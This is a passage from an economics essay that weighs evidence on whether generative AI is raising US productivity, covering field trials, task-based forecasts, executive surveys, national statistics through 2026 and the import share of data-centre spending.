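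The growth record supports Gordon's view. One measure of American TFP that David reports, which adjusts for changes in the quality of labour and capital, grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. "Are New Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, also supports Gordon. They calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and found that research productivity had declined in farming and medicine too.

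The economic historian Joel Mokyr replies that a list of past inventions is a poor guide to future ones. In his view, science advances largely because of better instruments, as astronomy did after the telescope, and researchers today have far better instruments than any earlier generation. Baily and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, comparing it to the compound microscope, which made little difference to most workplaces but helped scientists make discoveries that did. They conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a tool for making discoveries, and so could speed up growth for longer than a tool that only saves office workers' time.

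Gordon is right that indoor plumbing can only be introduced once, and his account of the past has held up well. His forecast is weaker because it assumes research will keep getting harder, which a good research tool would change. But even a great acceleration in science would take some years to affect output per hour, because discoveries have to be turned into products, and new drugs need trials and new materials need factories. Someone who expects AI to repeat the gains of 1870–1970 also has to explain how it will change physical life as much as indoor plumbing did.

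### Is AI moving faster?

The delays seem to have become shorter:

| Technology | Start | Later spread | Strongest gains | Years from start to gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Equal to water power in 1830 | 1850–70 | 81 |
| Electric motors in US factories | First use, 1883 | Just over half of factory power in 1919 | 1919–29 | 36 |
| Computers in the US | First microprocessor, 1971 | 13.8 percent of the services of business equipment in 1990 | 1995–2004 | 24 |

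The last column depends heavily on the starting date. Companies were buying computers in the early 1950s, and counting from then would make the wait more than 40 years, longer than for electricity. With AI, likewise, an optimist can count from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while a sceptic can count from the 1950s, when AI research began.

People have started using generative AI quickly, but the number of users doesn't measure how much work it does. About 115 million Americans were using it by March 2026, less than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and they didn't need new wiring or machines to start. Electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of factory power 16 years after their first use. These figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, while the share of factory power measures how much of the work the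 motors did. Even that share didn't measure the benefit of electrification, since a factory that had replaced its steam engine with one big motor would have counted as fully electrified while still missing most of the benefit.

Evidence that AI improves companies' results is weaker than evidence that companies use it. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. They expect AI to raise productivity, but note that putting a revolutionary technology to work has always taken a long time.

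The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares the present with the mid-1990s. It uses a statistical model in which the economy alternates between long periods of high and low average productivity growth to estimate the probability that a high-growth period is under way. For the last quarter of 2025, the probability was about 57 percent using output per hour but only 21 percent using TFP, adjusted to exclude changes in how intensively companies use their workers and equipment.

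Output per hour also began to pull away from TFP around mid-1996, early in the computer boom. When the San Francisco Fed's economists ran their model on data that stopped in 1997, both probabilities were rising and output per hour gave the more hopeful reading, but neither was conclusive. The evidence available to economists at the time was even weaker, because the early estimates were less accurate than the revised figures the model uses.

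The comparison shows that a boom can follow an uncertain reading, but it is weak evidence that one will. Heavy spending on equipment raises output per hour for a while even if the equipment proves not to be worth its cost, so a wasteful investment boom could produce the same gap. We also can't tell from one precedent how often similar readings were not followed by a boom. By mid-2026 some economists claimed that AI had passed the low point of the J-curve, but checking that claim requires more recent data.

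### What would refute the argument from delay

Any disappointing productivity figure can be explained away by saying that the gains will come later. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 corporate executives. The executives believed AI had raised productivity more than the researchers could detect in measures such as revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". They may be right, but executives who had overestimated their gains would have given the same answers.

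The choice of examples also makes the argument look stronger than it is, since steam, electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded. David recalls the early atomic age, with its promises of power "too cheap to meter", a phrase that Altman now adapts for intelligence. Ten years into that age, a supporter of nuclear power could have pointed to the slow start of electricity, and the comparison would have been misleading. David warned that a transition may lead companies into "blind alleys" and that its success is not assured.

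The argument can still be tested, starting with the companies that have gone furthest in adopting AI. In the 1920s, American industries that electrified more of their machinery got more output from each unit of capital, and the link grew stronger over the decade. If AI follows the same path, companies that rebuilt their work around it several years ago should now be getting more from their labour and capital than similar companies that did not. If they are no better off, there is little reason to expect the rest of the economy to gain by copying them.

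If the J-curve applies to AI, companies should also be putting a growing number of hours into training and redesign, which a survey of employers could measure. Companies that put in few hours would build little hidden capital to raise output later. If the hours are many, measured TFP growth should speed up once they level off. Several years of level hours without that speedup would be strong evidence against the claim that AI's benefits were merely uncounted.

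The date by which optimists should expect AI to raise productivity depends on the precedent they choose. Counting from 2022, a delay as long as steam's would last until about 2103, electricity's until 2058, and computers' until 2046. Most of these dates are too distant for many of today's forecasters to be held to them. But many optimists also say that AI is spreading faster than any technology before it, which weakens the case for an equally long delay. Someone who thinks that businesses are absorbing AI twice as fast as they absorbed the microprocessor should expect a clear rise in national productivity growth by about 2034, and should be willing to change their mind if it has not come.

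## From faster tasks to national productivity

AI can raise national productivity only by first making particular tasks cheaper. Researchers have measured this effect in many trials, and economists use a simple formula to turn the results into national forecasts. But forecasts that use the formula differ tenfold, and most executives have yet to notice a productivity gain in their own companies.

### Trials of the first tools

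Most of the trials tested tools that few people would choose today. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two generations of AI for programmers. First-generation tools, such as the original GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, suggest code that a programmer has to read, adapt and run. Second-generation tools, or agents, open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again. Agents improved quickly. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best model of late 2023 solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 solved more than 70 percent of a human-vetted set.

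*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study outside programming. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company that gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant, which used a version of GPT-3 and is older than ChatGPT, suggested replies for workers to send to customers. It raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15 percent. Beginners gained 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, but the staggered start comes close to an experiment, provided that the early groups were not about to improve anyway.

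Programming has enough studies to average. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. Because some studies timed tasks and others counted changes to code, it expresses every gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary. The average gain was 0.33. It was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, but the last two estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, whereas working programmers have to deal with old code and other people.

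The company average comes from only a few studies, and the largest field experiments were more encouraging. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a first-generation code-completion tool to a random selection of their developers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that, among 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent.

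METR, a research group that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to list 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 models. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown result is now out of date, but the error in the developers' estimates is still a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time they save.

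In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with 57 developers, many of whom now used agents. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that took two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. Other developers would not take part at all, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The real time saving was therefore probably larger than measured.

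### Trials of newer tools

Randomised trials of recent models are scarce. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports one from autumn 2025, in which 1,174 Argentine adults answered a fictional boss's email about a business problem, with or without an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and by 0.83 for those with more, which closed three-quarters of the gap between the two groups. These effects are very large, but the exercise took about 20 minutes and required no knowledge of a particular firm.

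*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a randomised trial of a 2026 agent. It tested Figma Make, a tool that builds working designs from a conversation, by having 50 designers and 50 product managers make three changes to a social media app. Among participants who finished, those with the tool took about 20 percent less time. Product managers saved the most time, while designers saved time only on the hardest task and had no significant saving overall. Stewart and colleagues work for Figma, and comparing only those who finished can mislead if the tool affects who finishes.

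Larger studies of agents lack random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or Microsoft's own Copilot agent merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, and merging it means accepting it. The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so part of the gain may reflect who they were or what they were working on.

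The most impressive trial for anyone hoping for cheaper necessities tested an AI system that reads X-rays. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas describes this Swedish experiment, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening or to screening with the AI system. The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists, and screening detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group. But reading scans is only one part of caring for cancer patients, and the tasks in nearly all of these trials are likewise only part of a larger job. To estimate what faster tasks are worth to a country, economists need to know what share of the country's work those tasks make up.

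### Adding up the savings

Charles Hulten worked out the standard way of doing this in 1978. Suppose a task accounts for a share *s* of a country's costs, and a new technology cuts its cost by a fraction *c*. Hulten's theorem puts the rise in TFP at roughly *s* × *c*, and for several tasks the gains add up:

growth of TFP ≈ *s*₁ × *c*₁ + *s*₂ × *c*₂ + …

If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of costs and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 0.6 percent fewer resources. The result is the same whether the bookkeepers work for a bakery or for an accounting firm that bills the bakery. The theorem assumes competitive markets and small changes. If bookkeeping became almost free, its share of costs would shrink as it got cheaper, and the country would gain little overall because the other tasks would still require resources.

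Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to forecast AI's effect over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out their inputs:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
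| Share of those tasks in which using AI is profitable | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | 10.3 |

In Acemoglu's column, AI could affect a fifth of GDP, but companies would find it profitable for only 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of GDP. The 27 percent saving is an average from two early experiments, including the customer-support study. The saving applies only to labour, which makes up a little over half of the costs, so the tasks become about 14 percent cheaper overall. Applied to 4.6 percent of GDP, that comes to 0.66 percent of GDP.

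Replacing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows where the gap comes from. With Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent in the first row, his forecast rises to 2.0 percent. Also using their 50 percent in the second row raises it to 4.3 percent, and adding their larger saving raises it to 6.4 percent. Labour's share accounts for the small remainder. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the economy AI will reach, and less about how well it works when people use it.

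Acemoglu thought even 0.66 percent was probably too high, because the early experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brought his forecast below 0.55 percent, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Aghion and Bunel's estimates vary widely, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The lowest estimate matches Acemoglu's forecast.

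The central forecasts average about 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year over ten years. American TFP has grown by 0.9 percent a year since 1987, so the higher forecast would be a large acceleration. Nobody could detect the lower one in the national figures, because a routine revision to a single year can be three times as large. Neither calculation includes new products or faster scientific research, which may eventually matter more than cheaper office work.

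### Updating the forecast for 2026

Both forecasts predate the wide use of agents. One measure of the change since then is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

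If companies could profitably use AI for 41.3 percent of the exposed tasks instead of 23 percent, and Acemoglu's other inputs stayed the same, his forecast would rise from 0.66 to 1.2 percent over ten years. Even at 100 percent, it would be only 2.9 percent. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a large forecast requires several of them to rise together. Agents may well have raised several, since a system that can finish a whole project can affect more kinds of work than one that suggests sentences.

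The MIT Stone Center also gives three scenarios from a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and four co-authors. The scenarios vary three inputs at once, and TFP rises by 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 percent over the six years to 2030. In the highest scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, companies use it in 60 percent of cases, and it makes the work more than twice as productive. The range mainly shows that the formula cannot narrow the estimate much without better data on AI use.

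Using 41.3 percent in the formula is only an illustration, because a benchmark score is not a share of tasks. The index covers projects that a client can describe in writing and receive as files, which leaves out nursing, bricklaying and most meetings. It doesn't weight projects by how much the country spends on that kind of work. It also counts each project as either a success or a failure, although a failed attempt may save a person time and someone still has to check a successful one.

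The cost of checking an AI's work can make its score matter more or less than it seems to. Suppose a client normally pays a freelancer $1,000 for a project. An AI attempt costs $20, plus $150 for someone's time to check it, and the client hires the freelancer if it fails. If the AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, trying it first costs $1,145 on average, more than hiring the freelancer directly. If it succeeds 41.3 percent of the time, the average cost falls to $757, a saving of 24 percent.

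A higher benchmark score may also make no visible difference to how much work gets done. On 12 June 2026, an American export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But over 90 percent of the pull requests were merged anyway, and in a sample of 2,019, 95 percent were merged by the same developer who wrote them. Merging is therefore a weak test of quality here, and comparing two strong models doesn't measure the value of having AI rather than none.

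### Where the savings go

A saving on a task can fail to show up in a company's accounts. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They compared developers who started using AI with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code completion and agents, relative to what the developers produced before.

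| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new apps has risen in most of the big online stores since mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total downloads or ratings of new apps, so the extra apps seem to have few users. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work between stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. The percentages also overstate the effect on total output, because each developer counts equally and the least active gained most. For example, a developer who goes from one commit a week to two gains 100 percent.

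A hypothetical firm shows how the losses add up. Its 100 employees work a total of 4,000 hours a week. Sixty of them use AI for tasks that used to take each of them ten hours a week, and it cuts that time by 40 percent. This saves 240 hours, or 6 percent of the firm's total. Checking and correcting the AI's work takes 80 of those hours. Another 60 go to longer breaks or to waiting for colleagues and clients who are no faster than before. The remaining 100 hours are equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs. If the firm uses them neither to sell more nor to employ fewer people, its sales per employee stay the same.

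Checking and correcting AI output takes a lot of time in practice. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey in which 67 technical workers described what made them lose time when using coding agents. The most common cause was wrong or poor output, mentioned in 49 percent of answers, followed by trouble with accounts and other tools (24 percent), giving instructions (21 percent) and checking (18 percent). Some answers mentioned more than one cause. The survey's figures for hours saved leave out the time people spend on AI-generated material from their colleagues, which can be substantial.

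That material can pile up quickly. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) worked at an organisation whose AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The interviewee had no way to say what the code was worth. Another warned that one person's speed can slow the whole team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites usage records from 22,000 developers that support this warning. Individual gains had lasted until May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains.

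Saved hours can also be the wrong measure of what a company gains. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so the time they would have needed to produce the same output by hand is an upper limit on the time saved. A manager who has AI draw ten charts for a meeting that needed one has not saved the work of drawing the other nine by hand. But some of the extra work is valuable. Quispe and Xu found that developers wrote in an average of less than one programming language a month before adopting Claude Code, and in about two and a half more after adopting it. Many of the projects in those additional languages might never have started without it.

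People's own estimates of how much AI helps their work are much higher than the measured gains. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

### What companies report

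Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that published estimates of the share of companies using AI differ by more than a factor of ten because of differences in samples and questions. They surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. In December 2026 Fortune reported Census Bureau data showing that only a quarter of American businesses used it, though the share was above 60 percent in computing and publishing.

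People who use AI at work often use it lightly. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2026 that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov's survey used it regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week. Use of agents is growing faster, from a smaller base. OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that active users of its Codex agent increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

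At the start of 2026, 89 percent of the executives reported that AI had not changed productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no change in employment. The survey defined productivity as sales per employee. The executives were mostly describing first-generation tools, because agents had been widely available for less than a year.

Financial executives in the Federal Reserve survey, which ran at about the same time, were more positive. Baslandze and colleagues found that the executives' estimates of the gain in output per worker for 2025 averaged 1.8 percent. The changes in revenue and staff that the executives attributed to AI implied smaller gains of about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

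The revenue-based figures are easier to reconcile with Yotzov's survey. If only 11 percent of firms had gained, an average of 1.8 percent would require those firms to have gained about 16 percent each. Averages of 0.4 to 0.8 percent would require gains of roughly 4 to 7 percent, which is believable for the most enthusiastic users. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differ. In the survey of financial executives, more than 40 percent of companies had also invested nothing in AI in 2025, most often because they thought the technology was immature or their staff untrained.

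Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official Danish data on 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, so their results don't rely on opinions about productivity. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. Imas reports that in firms that provided chatbots and training, 93 percent of workers had used AI for work and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had not changed earnings, wages or recorded hours on average, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not quickly change earnings or hours, but weaker evidence about productivity, because workers can produce more in the same hours without getting a raise and the records end before AI agents arrived.

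*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) finds productivity gains among firms that invest in AI, and attributes them to staff with AI skills who build up lasting knowledge of how to run that particular business more efficiently. This is what we would expect if AI, like the electric motor, mainly benefits companies that reorganise. But well-run companies may also be more likely to hire such people, so AI may not explain all of their success.

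Executives expect larger gains soon. On average, those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. They expected output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer employees. American executives expected a gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. That is slightly more than Aghion and Bunel's central forecast and about ten times Acemoglu's, although the executives were predicting sales per employee and the economists were predicting TFP. Company accounts should show by early 2029 whether the executives were right.

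## What national statistics show about AI by late 2026

American executives expect gains from AI by 2029. National statistics already cover almost four years since ChatGPT's release, and they show output per hour growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Economists disagree about whether AI is a major reason. Some of the best-known figures in the debate measure what companies spend on building AI rather than what anyone gains from using it.

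### The record to September 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. Forecasters had expected 2.8 percent. Growth over the year to that quarter, which is the better guide to the trend, was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

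Both figures may change when the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a revised estimate, planned for 8 December. The estimate of second-quarter growth has already changed. The agency put it at 1.4 percent in September, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gives 2.1 percent, which fits the yearly total better.

Longer averages come from the September release by the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

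| Period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Since late 2019, output per hour has grown 0.6 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. After six and a half years, an hour of work produces about 4 percent more than it would have at the old pace. This is welcome, but it only returns growth to its average since 1947. The Productivity Institute is more optimistic and puts the current trend at 2.5 percent a year, up from less than 2 percent between 2009 and 2019.

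### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea of the productivity J-curve, argued in February 2026 that AI had begun to raise American productivity. He estimated that output per hour had grown by 2.7 percent in 2025. He based this partly on evidence that employers had added fewer workers than statisticians first thought, while output had held up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours the following month, but it soon cut its estimate of output for the end of 2025 as well. It now estimates that productivity grew by 2.1 percent that year.

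Growth of 2.7 percent would have been 1.2 points above the 2007–19 average, but 2.1 percent is only 0.6 points above it, which leaves much less growth that AI could have caused. Growth also slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024, even though more people were using AI in 2025 and the tools were better. Anyone who thinks AI's gains arrived in 2025 has to explain that slowdown.

The economist Alex Imas, who has collected many of the trials of AI at work, also saw early signs of AI's effects in the national figures by March 2026. The trials make this plausible, since large savings on common tasks should eventually appear in those figures, but the trials can't show that this has happened yet.

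Productivity figures for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, are somewhat better evidence for the optimists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, these corporations' output per hour grew by 3.1 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for all nonfarm businesses. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so corporations are roughly where one would look for its effects. But corporate productivity had also grown by 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.9 percent in 2025, so there has been no sudden change.

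Executives are another source of evidence, because they know things about their businesses that statisticians don't. In the Federal Reserve's survey of financial executives, the average estimate was that AI raised output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025. If that were true of the whole economy, AI would account for nearly all of the year's 2.1 percent growth. That seems too high, because growth accounting attributes 0.4 percentage points of the growth to a more skilled workforce, and companies were also buying ordinary machinery. The same executives' answers about revenue and staff imply gains of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, which are easier to believe. If the surveyed companies were typical, AI would account for between a fifth and two-fifths of national growth.

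### The pickup came before most of the AI

Carollo and colleagues, staff economists at the Federal Reserve, find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so they had not seen the strong third-quarter figures. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects, but point out that most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

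A rough calculation from the official figures supports them. Output per hour grew by about 2.1 percent a year both from the end of 2019 to the end of 2023 and from then until the middle of 2026. Including the third quarter of 2026 raises the later figure to about 2.3 percent. Growth had averaged 1.5 percent a year in 2007–19, so nearly all of the improvement had happened by the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had made much use of it.

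Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so this measure does not support the optimists' case either.

The timing doesn't show whether AI has contributed to productivity growth. Whatever raised growth after 2019 may have been temporary. If its effect was fading by 2024, growth should have fallen back, and AI may be the reason it didn't. The steady 2.1 percent rate could then combine a shrinking contribution from the older causes with a growing one from AI. To test this, researchers need data more detailed than the national total, so they can see whether productivity improved most where people use AI most.

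### Comparing industries

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose that output per hour in banking and software grew by 3 percent a year before AI and 3.5 percent afterwards, while in construction and hotels it grew by 1 percent before and 1.2 percent afterwards. Banking and software's lead in growth widened from 2 percentage points to 2.3, and the method attributes only that 0.3-point increase to AI.

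The method works if the lead would have stayed the same without AI. If hotels grew slowly in the later period because fewer tourists came, that would also widen the lead, and the method would wrongly count the increase as a benefit of AI.

Highfill and Samuels applied this method to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's industry accounts. They ranked broad sectors by the share of companies using AI, as reported in Census Bureau surveys, and treated the top quarter as AI-intensive. They then compared growth in 2022 and 2023 with growth from 1998 to 2021. Output per hour and TFP grew much faster in the AI-intensive sectors after 2021 than in the others. In their main model, AI raised productivity and let companies use fewer inputs.

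A sector could count as "AI-intensive" even if few of its companies used AI. In 2022, a sector needed only about 7.1 percent of its companies to report using AI to be in the top quarter, and the surveys counted companies that had only tested it. Information and professional services qualified, as expected, but so did real estate. Finance was in the top quarter in 2018 but not in 2022. If AI caused a large productivity gain across a sector where more than nine in ten companies did not report using it, the few that did must have been very large or remarkably successful.

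The choice of years is a more serious problem. Highfill and Samuels chose 2022 because public interest in AI took off that year, but ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November, so half of their "after" period falls almost entirely before it. The surveys also cover older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition and machine vision, so an effect in 2022 is possible, but it wouldn't be evidence about chatbots or agents.

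When Highfill and Samuels made different assumptions about when AI became widespread, their results were less robust, although the second model did suggest that AI saved labour. An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the AI-intensive sectors' lead was one point in every year up to 2020, nothing in 2021, three points in 2022 and two points in 2023:

| Assumed start of AI's effect | Average lead before | Average lead after | Credit to AI |
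|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 points |
| 2022 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 points |
| 2023 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 point |

The estimate more than doubles from the first row to the second, even though the sectors are the same in both. The "after" period covers only two or three years, so one unusual year can change the estimate a lot. The years after the pandemic were very unusual, with national TFP jumping in 2021 and falling in 2022.

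The main model also links AI with a shift towards younger workers with less education. AI might have caused this shift, but it also resembles what happened when the economy reopened and companies rehired the less skilled workers who had lost their jobs in 2020. Highfill and Samuels describe their estimates as early and in need of more research.

More recent data offer less evidence that AI has raised productivity. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026), divides industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity does seem to grow faster in the most exposed group, which consists of information, finance, and professional and business services. But all three groups have followed fairly consistent trends over time, and the gap in growth rates has not clearly widened. Soto and colleagues conclude that the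 gains in individual tasks do not yet seem to add up to a national gain.

Economists at Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion, finding no relationship between AI and productivity across the economy as a whole.

The detailed industry figures for 2025 also show little sign of an AI boom. Output per hour rose in 35 of 46 trade industries, but in only 15 of the 30 service industries that the Bureau of Labor Statistics selected. It grew by 4.4 percent in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail, both of which Soto and colleagues place in their middle group for exposure to AI. Wholesalers may use AI to plan deliveries or manage stock, but if AI were the main cause of productivity growth, offices would probably benefit before warehouses and shops.

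Optimists reasonably reply that statisticians are bad at measuring what offices produce. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, and competition forces it to halve its fee. If the price index misses the cut, the firm will appear to produce half as much in half the hours, so its measured productivity will not change. If the firm cut its fee by more than its hours, it would appear to have become less productive.

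Comparing industries can also miss benefits that pass from one industry to another. If AI lets an engineering firm design bridges more cheaply, some of the gain may go to the construction company that builds them. Construction is in the least exposed group, so its improvement would narrow the gap researchers are looking for between more and less exposed industries.

These problems could hide a modest effect, especially a new one, but they seem less likely to hide a large effect in every exposed industry at once. Soto and colleagues say that a widening gap between the most and least exposed industries could be early evidence of gains from AI, but they caution that the industries may have been on different paths regardless of AI. By July 2026 they had not found a clear widening of the gap.

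### Imported chips and the building boom

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it to do anything useful, because companies first have to build the data centres. If a company built a data centre and never switched it on, the construction would still count in GDP. Growth from construction is therefore poor evidence that AI makes people more productive.

Furman (2026), a Harvard economist, writes in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment that fill them, is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP. This already exceeds the telecoms and fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s. He cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the build-out will end up bigger than any earlier investment boom, including the railways.

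Most of this spending adds nothing to American GDP, because the equipment comes from abroad. GDP is the sum of what buyers spend, with an adjustment for trade:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

When an American company buys a $10 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 million, so GDP does not change. The import itself does not reduce GDP, because statisticians subtract it only to remove what they have already counted in investment. They do this because GDP is meant to measure what a country makes.

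Furman assumes that companies import close to 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and about 10 percent of the construction. Applied to an invented data centre that costs $100 million, those shares give:

| | Cost | Imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | $70 million | $63 million | $7 million |
| Communications equipment | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |
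| Construction | $20 million | $2 million | $18 million |
| Total | $100 million | $73 million | $27 million |

The building is a fifth of the cost but two-thirds of the contribution to GDP.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) suggests that the AI boom may play a bigger role in the economy than the headline statistics indicate. That is true in financial markets and company budgets, but GDP correctly excludes the value of imported servers because they were made in other countries.

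Ignoring imports can make the American economy look far more dependent on AI than it is. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier calculation by Furman that, without data centres and information technology, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Many people concluded that the economy would have stagnated without AI.

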